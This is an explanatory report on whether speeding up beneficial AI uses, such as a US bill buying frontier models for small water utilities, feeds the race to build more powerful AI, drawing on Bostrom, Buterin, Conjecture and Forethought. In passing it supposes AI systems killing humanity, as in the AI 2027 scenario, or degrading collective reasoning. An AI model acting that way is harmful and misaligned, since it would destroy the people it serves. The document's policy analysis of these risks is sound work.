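# Does speeding up beneficial uses of AI feed the race to build more powerful AI?

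## What selective acceleration is and why it might feed a race

Selective acceleration means deliberately speeding up the development or adoption of particular beneficial or defensive uses of AI, without trying to speed up AI in general. Many people who worry about advanced AI favour it because they want protective uses in place before dangerous ones spread. Critics, who often share this worry, reply that such programmes bring money and goodwill to the same companies that are racing to build more powerful systems. A bill now before the US Congress shows how one measure could both speed up beneficial uses and help those companies.

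### A bill to buy AI for waterworks

In late July 2026, hackers hit roughly thirty water systems in Minnesota within 48 hours, and attacks in New Jersey and other states followed. The Minnesota city of Braham had to shut down its well and treatment plant for several hours, and staff in two New Jersey towns turned valves by hand. *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (2026), a press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, reports these details and announces his response, the AI Cyber Defense Act.

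The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security buy access to the most capable AI models and give it free to operators of critical infrastructure, who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Small, rural, publicly owned and nonprofit operators would come first. The bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Gottheimer also counts hospitals as critical infrastructure, and cited a 2023 ransomware attack that forced two in New Jersey to divert ambulances. A separate federal pilot already offers rural hospitals free cybersecurity help (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*).

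Water systems illustrate the case for speeding up protective uses of AI. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, and 97 percent of them serve small communities, often with a handful of employees and no full-time security staff. According to government figures that Gottheimer quoted, more than one in ten have a critical vulnerability, and over 80 percent of those vulnerabilities included software flaws discovered before 2017. An AI tool that reads old code and drafts fixes would do work that these systems have no one to do.

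The department would buy the models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. Gottheimer named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies whose efforts the bill would support. Each sale would give a developer revenue, a public customer with a reason to want it to thrive, and an example of AI helping to keep drinking water safe that it could cite to sceptical legislators. The developer would not have to spend the revenue on more water security and could use it to train a stronger model.

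Sometimes the developers pay. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, ten times what the bill would authorise, to defenders of water systems, power grids, local governments and similar bodies. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that this is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants users to spend it within six months. Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half the US states, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Such gifts cost a developer money at first, but they also create users who know its tools and may later need someone to pay for them.

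### The terms of the dispute

Gottheimer complained that the tools exist but small towns cannot afford them. Economists and AI researchers would call this a diffusion lag, the delay between when an AI system can do something and when society widely uses it. His bill would shorten that lag for one application using models already on sale, so it requires no new invention. Other kinds of selective acceleration do require invention, such as paying a laboratory to build a system that designs vaccines. The difference matters later in this report because developers gain different things from invention and adoption.

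A capability race is a competition among companies or states to build more powerful AI first, in which each goes faster than it would alone. A company that fears coming second is less willing to spend time on testing, and governments have less time to write rules for the new systems.

A skill or tool is dual-use if it can serve both protection and harm. Gottheimer acknowledged this when presenting his own bill, saying that the technology that helps a small town's IT worker close one security gap can help a hostile government find a hundred more.

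The last term, counterfactual effect, matters most in this dispute. It means the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons why that difference may be smaller than it looks. Markets fill many of the best opportunities without outside help. Subsidised work may displace work that a company would have done anyway. Better models may soon make today's work easy to repeat, or pointless. By this reasoning, extra effort makes more difference where the market pays poorly, where help arrives at a crucial moment, or where the benefits of an early start compound. Small waterworks seem to be a good example of a poorly paying market.

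Still, the water bill does worse on this test than one might expect, because some of the protection it would provide is available by simpler means. The summer's attackers found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet and logged in. Taking a pump off the public internet doesn't require a frontier model, and Park Ridge, the town where Gottheimer spoke, already runs its system offline.

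The same test applies to the revenue. If the state pays for scans that a developer would otherwise have donated, the waterworks is no safer than it would have been, but the developer is richer. Companies already donate such services in Texas, where the federal government is running a six-month pilot of cyber and AI tools for water systems. Sabin (2026) reported on the pilot in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, and Starks notes that companies contribute their services voluntarily. Critics of the pilot also have a point, since help without a budget can stop whenever the companies lose interest. Public money may make the help more reliable, even where it adds little protection in the first year.

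### From Bostrom to d/acc

People have long tried to speed up protection. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg cites the Mohists of ancient China as an early case. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare among threatened cities to make aggression impractical.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern strategy "differential technological development". He started from the premise that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. The strategy is to use that influence to hold back dangerous technologies and bring forward beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines and diagnostics should come before weapons. Sandberg illustrates why the order matters by imagining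 a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages and the Americas escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

Shortly after defining the strategy, Bostrom lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help against other dangers. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen returned to this passage two decades later in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024). He suspects that few people would now put superintelligence on such a list, and wonders how much calling a technology defensive depends on which danger people happen to be discussing. He also gives harder examples, such as a missile shield, which protects a country but may make it readier to strike first. If well-informed people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive, a policy of accelerating defensive ones gives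 people a lot of room to accelerate whichever technologies they favor.

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, took up the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It was enthusiastic about technology in general but particularly cautious about AI. The essay proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin's follow-up essay (2025) summarises d/acc as a preference for technologies that improve the ability to defend rather than the ability to harm, and a preference for technologies that spread power rather than concentrate it. The water bill does well by the first standard but looks worse by the second, since thousands of scattered utilities would come to depend on a few developers.

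### Where selective acceleration sits among AI strategies

Anyone who wants to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive can speed something up or slow something down, and can target either the underlying technology (how developers design and train AI systems) or its applications. These two distinctions, which come from Forethought, give four kinds of strategy. Forethought calls the whole field "differential AI development".

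| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | Selective acceleration, such as AI code auditing for waterworks | Limits on risky uses, such as tools for automated break-ins |
| **Underlying technology** | Subsidies or research for designs that are easier to inspect | Taxes or heavier regulation for designs that seem more dangerous |

Selective acceleration is in the top left. Forethought calls it "differential application development" and thinks it more promising than slowing down risky developments. Its main paper, *AI Tools for Existential Security*, notes that a single group can often speed up a beneficial application without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus. According to the appendices, nearly everyone will welcome faster progress on something useful, while trying to slow others down is somewhat adversarial from the start.

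Both points can also be used against selective acceleration. If discouraging one investor achieves little because another steps in, encouraging one may achieve little for much the same reason. Forethought itself raises this substitution problem. Broad popularity is also what worries people who fear that useful applications will make frontier development politically impossible to restrict.

Slowing down also has some chance of working. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found that bans can work where the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, where few people want the technology, or where one body decides and enforces. Training a frontier model meets the first condition because it takes very large data centres, but it plainly fails the second, and it fails the third because several companies and states are involved.

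The rows of the table also overlap. As Forethought acknowledges, one generation's application can become the foundation for the next. Code auditing is an example, because a model that gets better at understanding and repairing software for a waterworks may also get better at the programming used in AI research.

### How it could backfire, and how it could help

There are four main routes by which a beneficial programme could speed up the capability race:

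- Money: revenue from the application, or investment that its success attracts, pays for the computing power and staff that go into stronger models.
- Political support: voters and officials who see AI protecting hospitals become less willing to restrain the companies that supply it.
- Spread of skill: people, methods and tools from the protective work find their way into frontier models or into the hands of attackers.
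- Cover for general acceleration: companies and governments that want faster AI across the board present it as defence, or as medicine, and escape the scrutiny that the broader project would attract.

Selective acceleration could still help even if the race continues or speeds up, mainly because early protection reduces the damage powerful AI can do or makes it matter less who gets it first.

### The comparison that organises the dispute

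When an application would have a real effect on the pace of AI, Forethought weighs the expected benefit of having it earlier against the downside of more powerful AI arriving earlier, when the world is less prepared.

The harm from the programme is roughly the number of months by which it brings powerful AI forward, multiplied by how bad it is to lose each month of preparation. People often argue about one of these factors while thinking of the other.

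An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first factor. Suppose each extra month of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. A programme that brings powerful AI forward by a day then adds about one chance in 30,000 of catastrophe, which is a serious risk to take for safer waterworks. A programme that brings it forward by a minute adds about one chance in 43 million. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about how much risk a programme adds, because one thinks it brings powerful AI forward by days and the other thinks by minutes.

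Either factor could have the opposite sign. Forethought points out that an application may draw talented people away from other AI work, which would delay powerful AI slightly. If one accepts Bostrom's 2002 view that superintelligence is worth getting early, an earlier arrival is a benefit rather than a harm. Few people in the present dispute hold that view, but it shows that the second factor depends on one's judgement about the world.

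The multiplication also oversimplifies, because a month is worth more to a society that uses it well, and some of the applications in question, such as tools that find security flaws, would help society do so. Accelerating them can improve preparation even while it shortens the time available. The two sides of the comparison are therefore not fully separate, and counting only the lost months overstates the harm.

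People estimate these quantities differently and so reach three main positions. Some think selective acceleration backfires, because beneficial uses do a lot to speed up AI development and each month lost does serious harm. Others would almost always speed up defensive deployment, because they think any one programme barely changes when powerful AI arrives, while the protection is real and urgent. A third group declines to give a general answer, because a negotiation tool and an automated researcher could add vastly different amounts to the race.

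## The case that it backfires

Critics who expect selective acceleration to backfire can accept that an AI code scanner makes a waterworks safer. They object to what else the purchase does. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. The earlier the most capable AI arrives, the likelier a catastrophe becomes.
2. Beneficial deployment makes it arrive earlier, by several routes at once.
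3. The people who run a beneficial programme cannot close those routes.
4. The protection they get in exchange is smaller, or comes later, than its promoters promise.

If all four hold, a programme can do everything it set out to do and still leave the world less safe.

The first premise rests on the fact that safety researchers, like legislators, need time to prepare. According to the Windows on Theory blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming better aligned (more likely to do what their developers intend) as they grow more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A faster pace leaves less time to close that gap. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

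To support the second premise, critics point to money, political support, the spread of skills and the use of beneficial projects as cover for speeding up AI in general. They think it matters that there are several routes, because blocking one leaves the others open. For example, OpenAI's free credit for water systems brings in no money at first but still wins goodwill.

The third premise is partly about accounting. If a city requires an AI developer to spend the city's fee on water security, the developer can agree and then move the same amount of its own money from security to training. A hospital also can't stop a senator from citing its success with AI in a speech against regulation. Buterin wants to speed up defensive technologies, but Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as writing that "we can't just accelerate the good" if the world is to avoid destruction or an irreversible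 trap.

The fourth premise looks weak for software repair, where the tools already work, and stronger for medicine. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all suggested that AI will help cure cancer or even all disease. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in training the largest models, disputed this in an April 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology. By some estimates, she said, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed flat. If that much new knowledge hasn't led to more approvals, more intelligence alone may not either. She blames biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*.

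### Conjecture's two excuses

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, is an early statement of the case, though it addresses a slightly different concern, that people make AI more capable and defend this as a help to alignment research. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. It also rejects two common excuses for doing so.

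One excuse is that others would soon do the same work anyway. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped invent that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that, before ChatGPT, the market put little pressure on them, so years may pass before anyone else pursues an idea that seems obvious to one person. It added that small gains early in a period of exponential growth have large effects later, and that if every alignment researcher used this excuse, their small accelerations would add up.

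The other excuse concerns a "capability overhang", a gap between what existing AI systems could do and what anyone has yet got them to do. On this view, people should make full use of today's systems so that a sudden jump doesn't surprise everyone later. Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Conjecture said a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and AI companies then trained their models to use it. Nobody has a theory that predicts which capabilities are safe in which model, so Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die that is more heavily weighted against us each time.

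Conjecture concluded that the case for advancing capabilities should be "overwhelming" before anyone acts on it. It compared advancing capabilities to theft, which most people think is sometimes justified, but only on much stronger evidence than they require for ordinary decisions.

The best objection to the argument about exponential growth came from Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he pointed out that the "small" gain in Conjecture's graph equalled all the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He also said that compounding adds nothing to the speedup. If capability grows exponentially at rate k, an advance that multiplies it by 1 + g brings every later threshold forward by ln(1 + g)/k, regardless of when the advance happens. If capability doubles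 every year, a 1 percent gain brings powerful AI forward by about five days.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20 percent a year becomes far more than $2 billion after a decade. That doesn't justify the graph, but it suggests a better argument: an early success might raise the growth rate itself. If powerful AI is ten years away and progress becomes 1 percent faster today, powerful AI arrives about 36 days early. If the same speed-up starts five years from now, it arrives only 18 days early, so on this argument, earlier gains do more to hasten powerful AI.

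Conjecture also described how this might happen. Chain-of-thought prompting made models more impressive and useful to customers, which drew attention and investment into the field. Another commenter replied that the technique spread about when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. A third, from the research group AI Impacts, said that in preliminary, unpublished data, a large advance in a technology seemed to have no effect on its later rate of progress. This is weak evidence against Conjecture's view. Christiano's side also replied that faster progress now means slower progress later.

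This exchange about customers connects the essay to selective acceleration. A waterworks that scans its code discovers no new capability, so most of what Conjecture wrote about discovery doesn't apply to it. But the waterworks is a customer, and a success there is good publicity. Whether the essay's warning extends to it therefore depends on how much customers and publicity speed up the race to build more powerful AI.

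### Who makes the case now

Most critics in 2026 attack the race itself and say little about protective uses. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's complaint supports the first premise. It also bears on the third, because a racing company will probably put spare money into the race.

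David Krueger, an AI safety professor in Montreal who founded a nonprofit to help society confront AI's risks, is more dismissive of protection. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He is arguing that protection falls short, which is different from arguing that it backfires. He also understates the value of protection. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60 percent should still value a safer water supply in the other 40 percent of futures, and Krueger allows that other measures may reduce the risk somewhat.

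Javorsky comes closer to the full argument. In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said that companies justify building superintelligence by promising to cure cancer, and back that promise with the successes of tools that have little to do with superintelligence. AI already helps to detect breast cancer early, predict whether a new drug will be toxic, and show surgeons whether they have removed a whole tumour. She credits small startups and universities with these tools, which learn from carefully chosen data about one problem. If she is right, a medical programme can help a frontier developer without paying it anything, by giving it more successes to cite.

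Javorsky also thinks the race takes money from cures. She compares the more than $540 billion going into superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. But the comparison doesn't show that investors who gave up on data centres would fund cancer research instead. Unlike a strict critic of selective acceleration, she wants more support for the specialised tools.

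Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast does not clearly serve even the selfish interests of the developers who do it. This weakens the excuse that others would do the work anyway, because competitors who understood their own interests might slow down.

### Who decides what is beneficial

Critics also distrust the people who judge which uses deserve acceleration. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and each has a financial interest in seeing its own products as protective. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that other motives also make people reluctant to slow AI down. They may hope to live long enough to enjoy what advanced AI could bring, such as a much longer life. They may also find working out how minds work too interesting to give up, or not want to obstruct a friend's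 project or look like Luddites.

Conjecture concluded from this that a plausible argument for acceleration is weaker evidence than it seems. Investors and the research world reward advances in capability, so people will find arguments for them faster and more easily than arguments against. As an illustration with invented numbers, if promoters could produce a convincing case for 95 percent of good programmes and 80 percent of harmful ones, someone who thought a programme equally likely to be good or harmful should, after hearing a convincing case, raise the chance that it is good only to about 54 percent.

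Bias does more damage when anyone can act alone. If ten groups independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. Conjecture treats this as a reason for caution, while Forethought counts the freedom to act alone as an advantage of accelerating beneficial applications. Each is right about some cases, because whether acting alone helps or does harm depends on how well the group has judged the project.

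Shah did not recognise the incentives that Conjecture described. The alignment researchers he knew felt uneasy about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and their peers pushed them towards safety work. Conjecture answered that such researchers still live among people who build AI and care about status. Shah's view of alignment researchers seems more convincing, but it doesn't answer the concern about companies that sell AI. A company's bias is a reason to discount what it says, but doesn't show that a particular programme does harm. Critics who have built careers on warning about AI have incentives too, so it is sensible to ask for evidence from people who don't gain either way.

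### What the argument needs

The first premise could be true even if beneficial programmes had no effect on the race. The case needs both the second and the third, because a route that a programme can close does no harm once it is closed. The fourth is independent of the rest, and in its extreme form it makes them unnecessary. As a commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* noted, if safety research doesn't make anyone safer, that is the main objection to it, and whether it also speeds up AI is secondary.

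If only one route is real, the argument still works in principle, but the harm is smaller and easier to remedy. If money is the only problem, a government could buy from suppliers that don't build frontier models, as hospitals can with the specialised tools Javorsky describes. If cover is the only problem, buying elsewhere would achieve little, and legislators would have to check whether programmes presented as medicine or defence really are. The claim that nobody can close the routes is most convincing when there are several and they strengthen one another, as when revenue pays for lobbying.

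Critics also need to show that the effects are large. Almost any use of AI helps the industry a little, so critics who object to any speedup at all would have to oppose AI that reads mammograms as well as AI that automates AI research. Grace complains that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. She was criticising people who dismiss slowing down AI because the slowdown can't last forever, but her complaint applies equally to critics who reject a programme because it speeds up AI by some unknown amount.

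The same commenter offered a way to estimate the size for safety research, by multiplying three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would do if they worked on capabilities directly, perhaps 10 percent.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, perhaps ten.

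Multiplying these guesses puts the harm at between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit. The commenter thought many people in the safety community put B closer to 100 percent, which would raise the harm to between 10 and 100 percent of the benefit. Some put B at 1,000 percent for good alignment work, which would make the harm at least equal to the benefit.

The waterworks programme in the AI Cyber Defense Act raises similar questions, but the bill would authorise only about $20 million a year, roughly one dollar for every 27,000 in Javorsky's figure for 2026. A critic of the bill therefore can't rely on the money alone, and has to show that the bill affects politics or other investors far more than its budget would suggest.

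## The case that defensive deployment is almost always worth speeding up

Most people who want to speed up defence see AI's danger as a reason to hurry, because attackers will use AI against waterworks and hospitals whether or not defenders have it. Vitalik Buterin's two essays on d/acc are the best-known statement of this view, though he is more cautious about AI than some who have adopted the name.

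### Buterin's four kinds of protection

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin starts from the harm done by delaying technology. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look small beside the gain. He also thinks people have to work to repair the damage that progress does, as they did to clear London's air and help the ozone layer recover. He expects the profit motive alone to lead people to some of the wrong technologies, so he wants them to choose deliberately which ones to develop.

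Buterin looks for defensive technologies in four spheres. Physical defence mainly means infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. He thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he considers tools for living without them even more underrated than missile shields. In biology, he wants air filters, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people anywhere could make from open-source instructions within a month. Digital defence includes secure chips in phones and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing who they are. Informational defence covers cases where people can't easily agree on who the attacker is. His favourite example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

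He also prefers defence on political grounds. Governments have less reason to punish people who spread a disease if vaccines come quickly, and less reason to spy on everyone to catch hackers if computers are secure.

Few of these technologies need a frontier model. An air filter, for example, doesn't speed up the capability race, so nobody in this dispute should object to it. The disagreement is about the part of d/acc that uses the most capable AI, such as automated code repair.

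### What he would do about AI itself

Buterin calls AI a new type of mind that could leave no human survivors. He is nearly as worried about a small group controlling it. In all nine of his social media polls on the question, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it, though his followers are not a random sample. He would rather people built tools that extend human thinking than agents that act alone.

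AI safety researchers replied that if superintelligence is six years away, it will arrive before most of these defences are ready. In his 2025 essay, Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay, and summarised it as a warning that accelerating the good is not enough. He proposed two ways to slow AI development. The milder one is legal liability, which might extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. A water company, for example, would then have a strong reason to secure its pumps. The stronger one is a "soft pause", in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

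Buterin regards both as stopgaps to buy time for defences, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. Citing him only in support of acceleration leaves out half of his position.

Buterin is more hopeful about what those defences could do. In one version of the scenario *AI 2027*, AI kills humanity with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that a world that had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 would very likely have wearable devices that print and inject treatments by mid-2030. These would only help if people were wearing them before the attack. London's smog, by contrast, did harm for decades, and people survived to fix it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some threats may arrive before AI can help to manage them, such as AI that damages a society's ability to reason together,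 or people who use only moderately capable AI to seize power. That risk is a good reason to bring protection forward, and to doubt that it will arrive in time by default.

### Four arguments for hurrying

Defenders don't control when attackers get capable models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best commercial ones. Suppose a model that can break into old pump controllers goes on sale in January, and a downloadable equivalent appears in July. A town that takes nine months to get the model and fix the flaws it finds is exposed from July to October. If a subsidy cuts the nine months to four, the town finishes in May, two months before the attackers can start.

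Defenders' purchases speed up the frontier, and downloadable models follow it, but if both dates in the example come a day earlier, the town still has six months between them. Everyone does lose a day of other preparation, which matters most for dangers that come from the frontier model itself. A more practical problem is that a subscription is of little use to a town with nobody to install the patches. A 2026 article in Lawfare argues that getting defensive AI to the organisations that need it takes concerted public and private work.

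Another argument is that markets supply too little protection because it is often a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it and nobody can easily be made to pay. Examples include fixing widely shared software and preventing an epidemic. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applies this idea to AI. Its examples include AI that checks whether scientific studies replicate, and research into medicines that nobody can patent. If companies wouldn't have done the work anyway, a public push makes a large difference.

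But this shows only that somebody should pay for protection, not that they should pay a frontier developer. Buterin himself complains that most leading projects in the fields he cares about are proprietary, which shifts attention to beating rivals. His biological defence fund, Balvi, requires open source. By that standard, paying independent engineers to repair shared code and publish the fixes looks better than buying subscriptions, although the engineers may want subscriptions too. He also admits that funding for public goods often goes to whatever is popular, while the obscure software that everything else depends on gets nothing.

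Supporters also say that delay is already leading to deaths and leaving systems insecure. Buterin criticises regulators who treat 20 deaths in a failed medical experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that has to turn ambulances away because nobody fixed its software. But the harm from delaying a programme is only the harm that the programme would have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. A code scanner would have saved almost none of those people, so the figure belongs in an argument about AI in general.

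Finally, supporters point out that one programme is a tiny part of a large industry, as the sums in the water bill suggest. *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 reply to Conjecture, similarly argues that Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, posed little danger and made people take faked images more seriously. It also suggests giving language models to "white hat" hackers, who break into systems with the owners' permission so the owners can fix them.

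Conjecture's warning that small accelerations add up also applies to the argument from size, and a small budget doesn't rule out a large political effect. Nobody knows at what level AI becomes uncontrollable, and a commenter on the reply noted that learning from exposure works best if people know that level and can all stop just before it.

### If earlier AI is not a cost

In these arguments, the earlier arrival of powerful AI is a small harm. Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that it is a benefit. If he is right, any general speed-up in AI from a defensive programme is another reason to support it.

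Barnett responds to Bostrom's older argument that even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction outweighs faster progress, because extinction would cost so many future lives. He replies that an asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed humanity could build their own civilisation. In his view, the stakes are therefore mainly the lives of the eight billion people alive today, who also stand to gain most from better medicine. He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

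He also thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This works for aeroplanes because investigators are still around after a crash to study it. The two sides disagree about whether AI failures would also leave people able to investigate them.

Barnett's view challenges moderate supporters of selective acceleration. When a commenter suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models, he answered that general-purpose agents would do far more for health. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, he says, because they also needed other industries, such as helium liquefaction. He expects that what makes agents most useful will also make them most dangerous. If so, selective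 acceleration cannot deliver the largest benefits.

Bostrom has calculated how superintelligence would affect life expectancy, counting only people alive today. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40.

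A second model allows for waiting while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this means waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes a little over nine years. Starting from 10 percent, the model says to launch immediately. Bostrom's later models add complications, such as people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which mostly lengthens the wait somewhat.

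In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes *Optimal timing for superintelligence* for ignoring future generations and what living people want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom replied in the comments on the paper that counting only existing people is not his overall view, but may be part of a sensible one. He also says in the paper that its models don't support any particular policy on their own.

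Bostrom's practical advice also differs from Buterin's. Buterin would deploy defensive tools now and hold superintelligence back. Bostrom would develop superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." But he gives selective acceleration some support. If an effective treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence, fewer people would die waiting for superintelligence, and the best time to launch it could be decades later.

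### Why measuring spillover cannot settle this

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments halt development. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk is the same 10 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is today. The two works differ in whose lives they count and in how they weigh longer lives against human extinction.

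About 170,000 people die each day, so a month's delay would mean roughly five million more deaths, assuming AI would have prevented them all. A 0.06 percentage point risk of extinction carries the same number of expected deaths, so someone who counts only living people should accept the delay if it cuts the risk by more than that. Someone who thinks the loss of future generations would be a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone alive should accept it for a cut of about 0.0006 percentage points.

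Suppose a researcher proved that a code-auditing programme brings powerful AI forward by one day. Barnett would count that day in the programme's favour, and Häggström would count it against. They would have to agree on the risk, and on whose lives matter, before the measurement could help settle their disagreement. But if the effect were close to zero, both could set that disagreement aside and judge the programme by how well it protects people.

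### What "almost always" would have to mean

A policy of speeding up every defensive programme may do harm even if most of the programmes are harmless. Suppose that 99 out of a hundred programmes bring powerful AI forward by a minute each and the other one brings it forward by a month. That one programme causes more than 99 percent of the total speed-up, even though it is still true that defensive programmes are almost always harmless. A supporter who relies on that general rule has no reason to look for the exception.

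Supporters could keep the rule for small programmes and examine the large ones separately. That would be sensible, but it would be a large concession, because the largest programmes may also protect the most people.

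## The case for deciding application by application

A programme's size is a poor guide to whether it needs scrutiny. A cheap benchmark that helps developers train better research agents could speed up the capability race more than an expensive scheme to patch old pumps. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's main paper on AI tools, would look instead at what the application does.

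Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start from the applications that could help people survive the arrival of powerful AI. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking, would help people see what is coming. Others, such as negotiation tools, would help rivals reach agreements. The rest address particular dangers, for example by screening DNA orders for pandemic viruses or automating AI safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think roughly 30 percent of people who work on existential risk should make such tools a focus.

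### Sorting the applications

The first step is to ask whether progress on an application would help anyone build better AI. A negotiation tool probably wouldn't. Forethought calls such applications peripheral, and sees only two ways they could affect how soon powerful AI arrives. They might hasten it by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, or delay it by occupying talented people who would otherwise have worked on other areas of AI. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so it would judge these applications almost entirely on their other merits.

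No figure supports that judgement, and the two effects may not offset each other. If the people who build negotiation tools come from safety research, no frontier developer loses staff and there is no delay. Some of the recommended methods also work by creating excitement. In a recorded conversation about the paper, Vaintrob suggested conferences, prizes and early prototypes to interest investors in a neglected application. Their money may come out of other AI projects, leaving the industry's total funding unchanged. But if enthusiasm can launch a new field, it may also help the rest of the AI industry.

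Other applications could speed up AI development directly. Automated research is the clearest case, because methods that automate one kind of research may help automate another. The second step is to weigh the benefit of having such an application earlier against the preparation time lost. Forethought adds that some applications will probably be worth it however bad one thinks that loss is. It expects the disadvantage of going without them to grow as AI does more of the world's important work.

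One of Forethought's main examples, AI that can do alignment research, needs this second step because it can probably also do research that makes AI more powerful. The case for building it is that safety techniques might keep up if people automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research.

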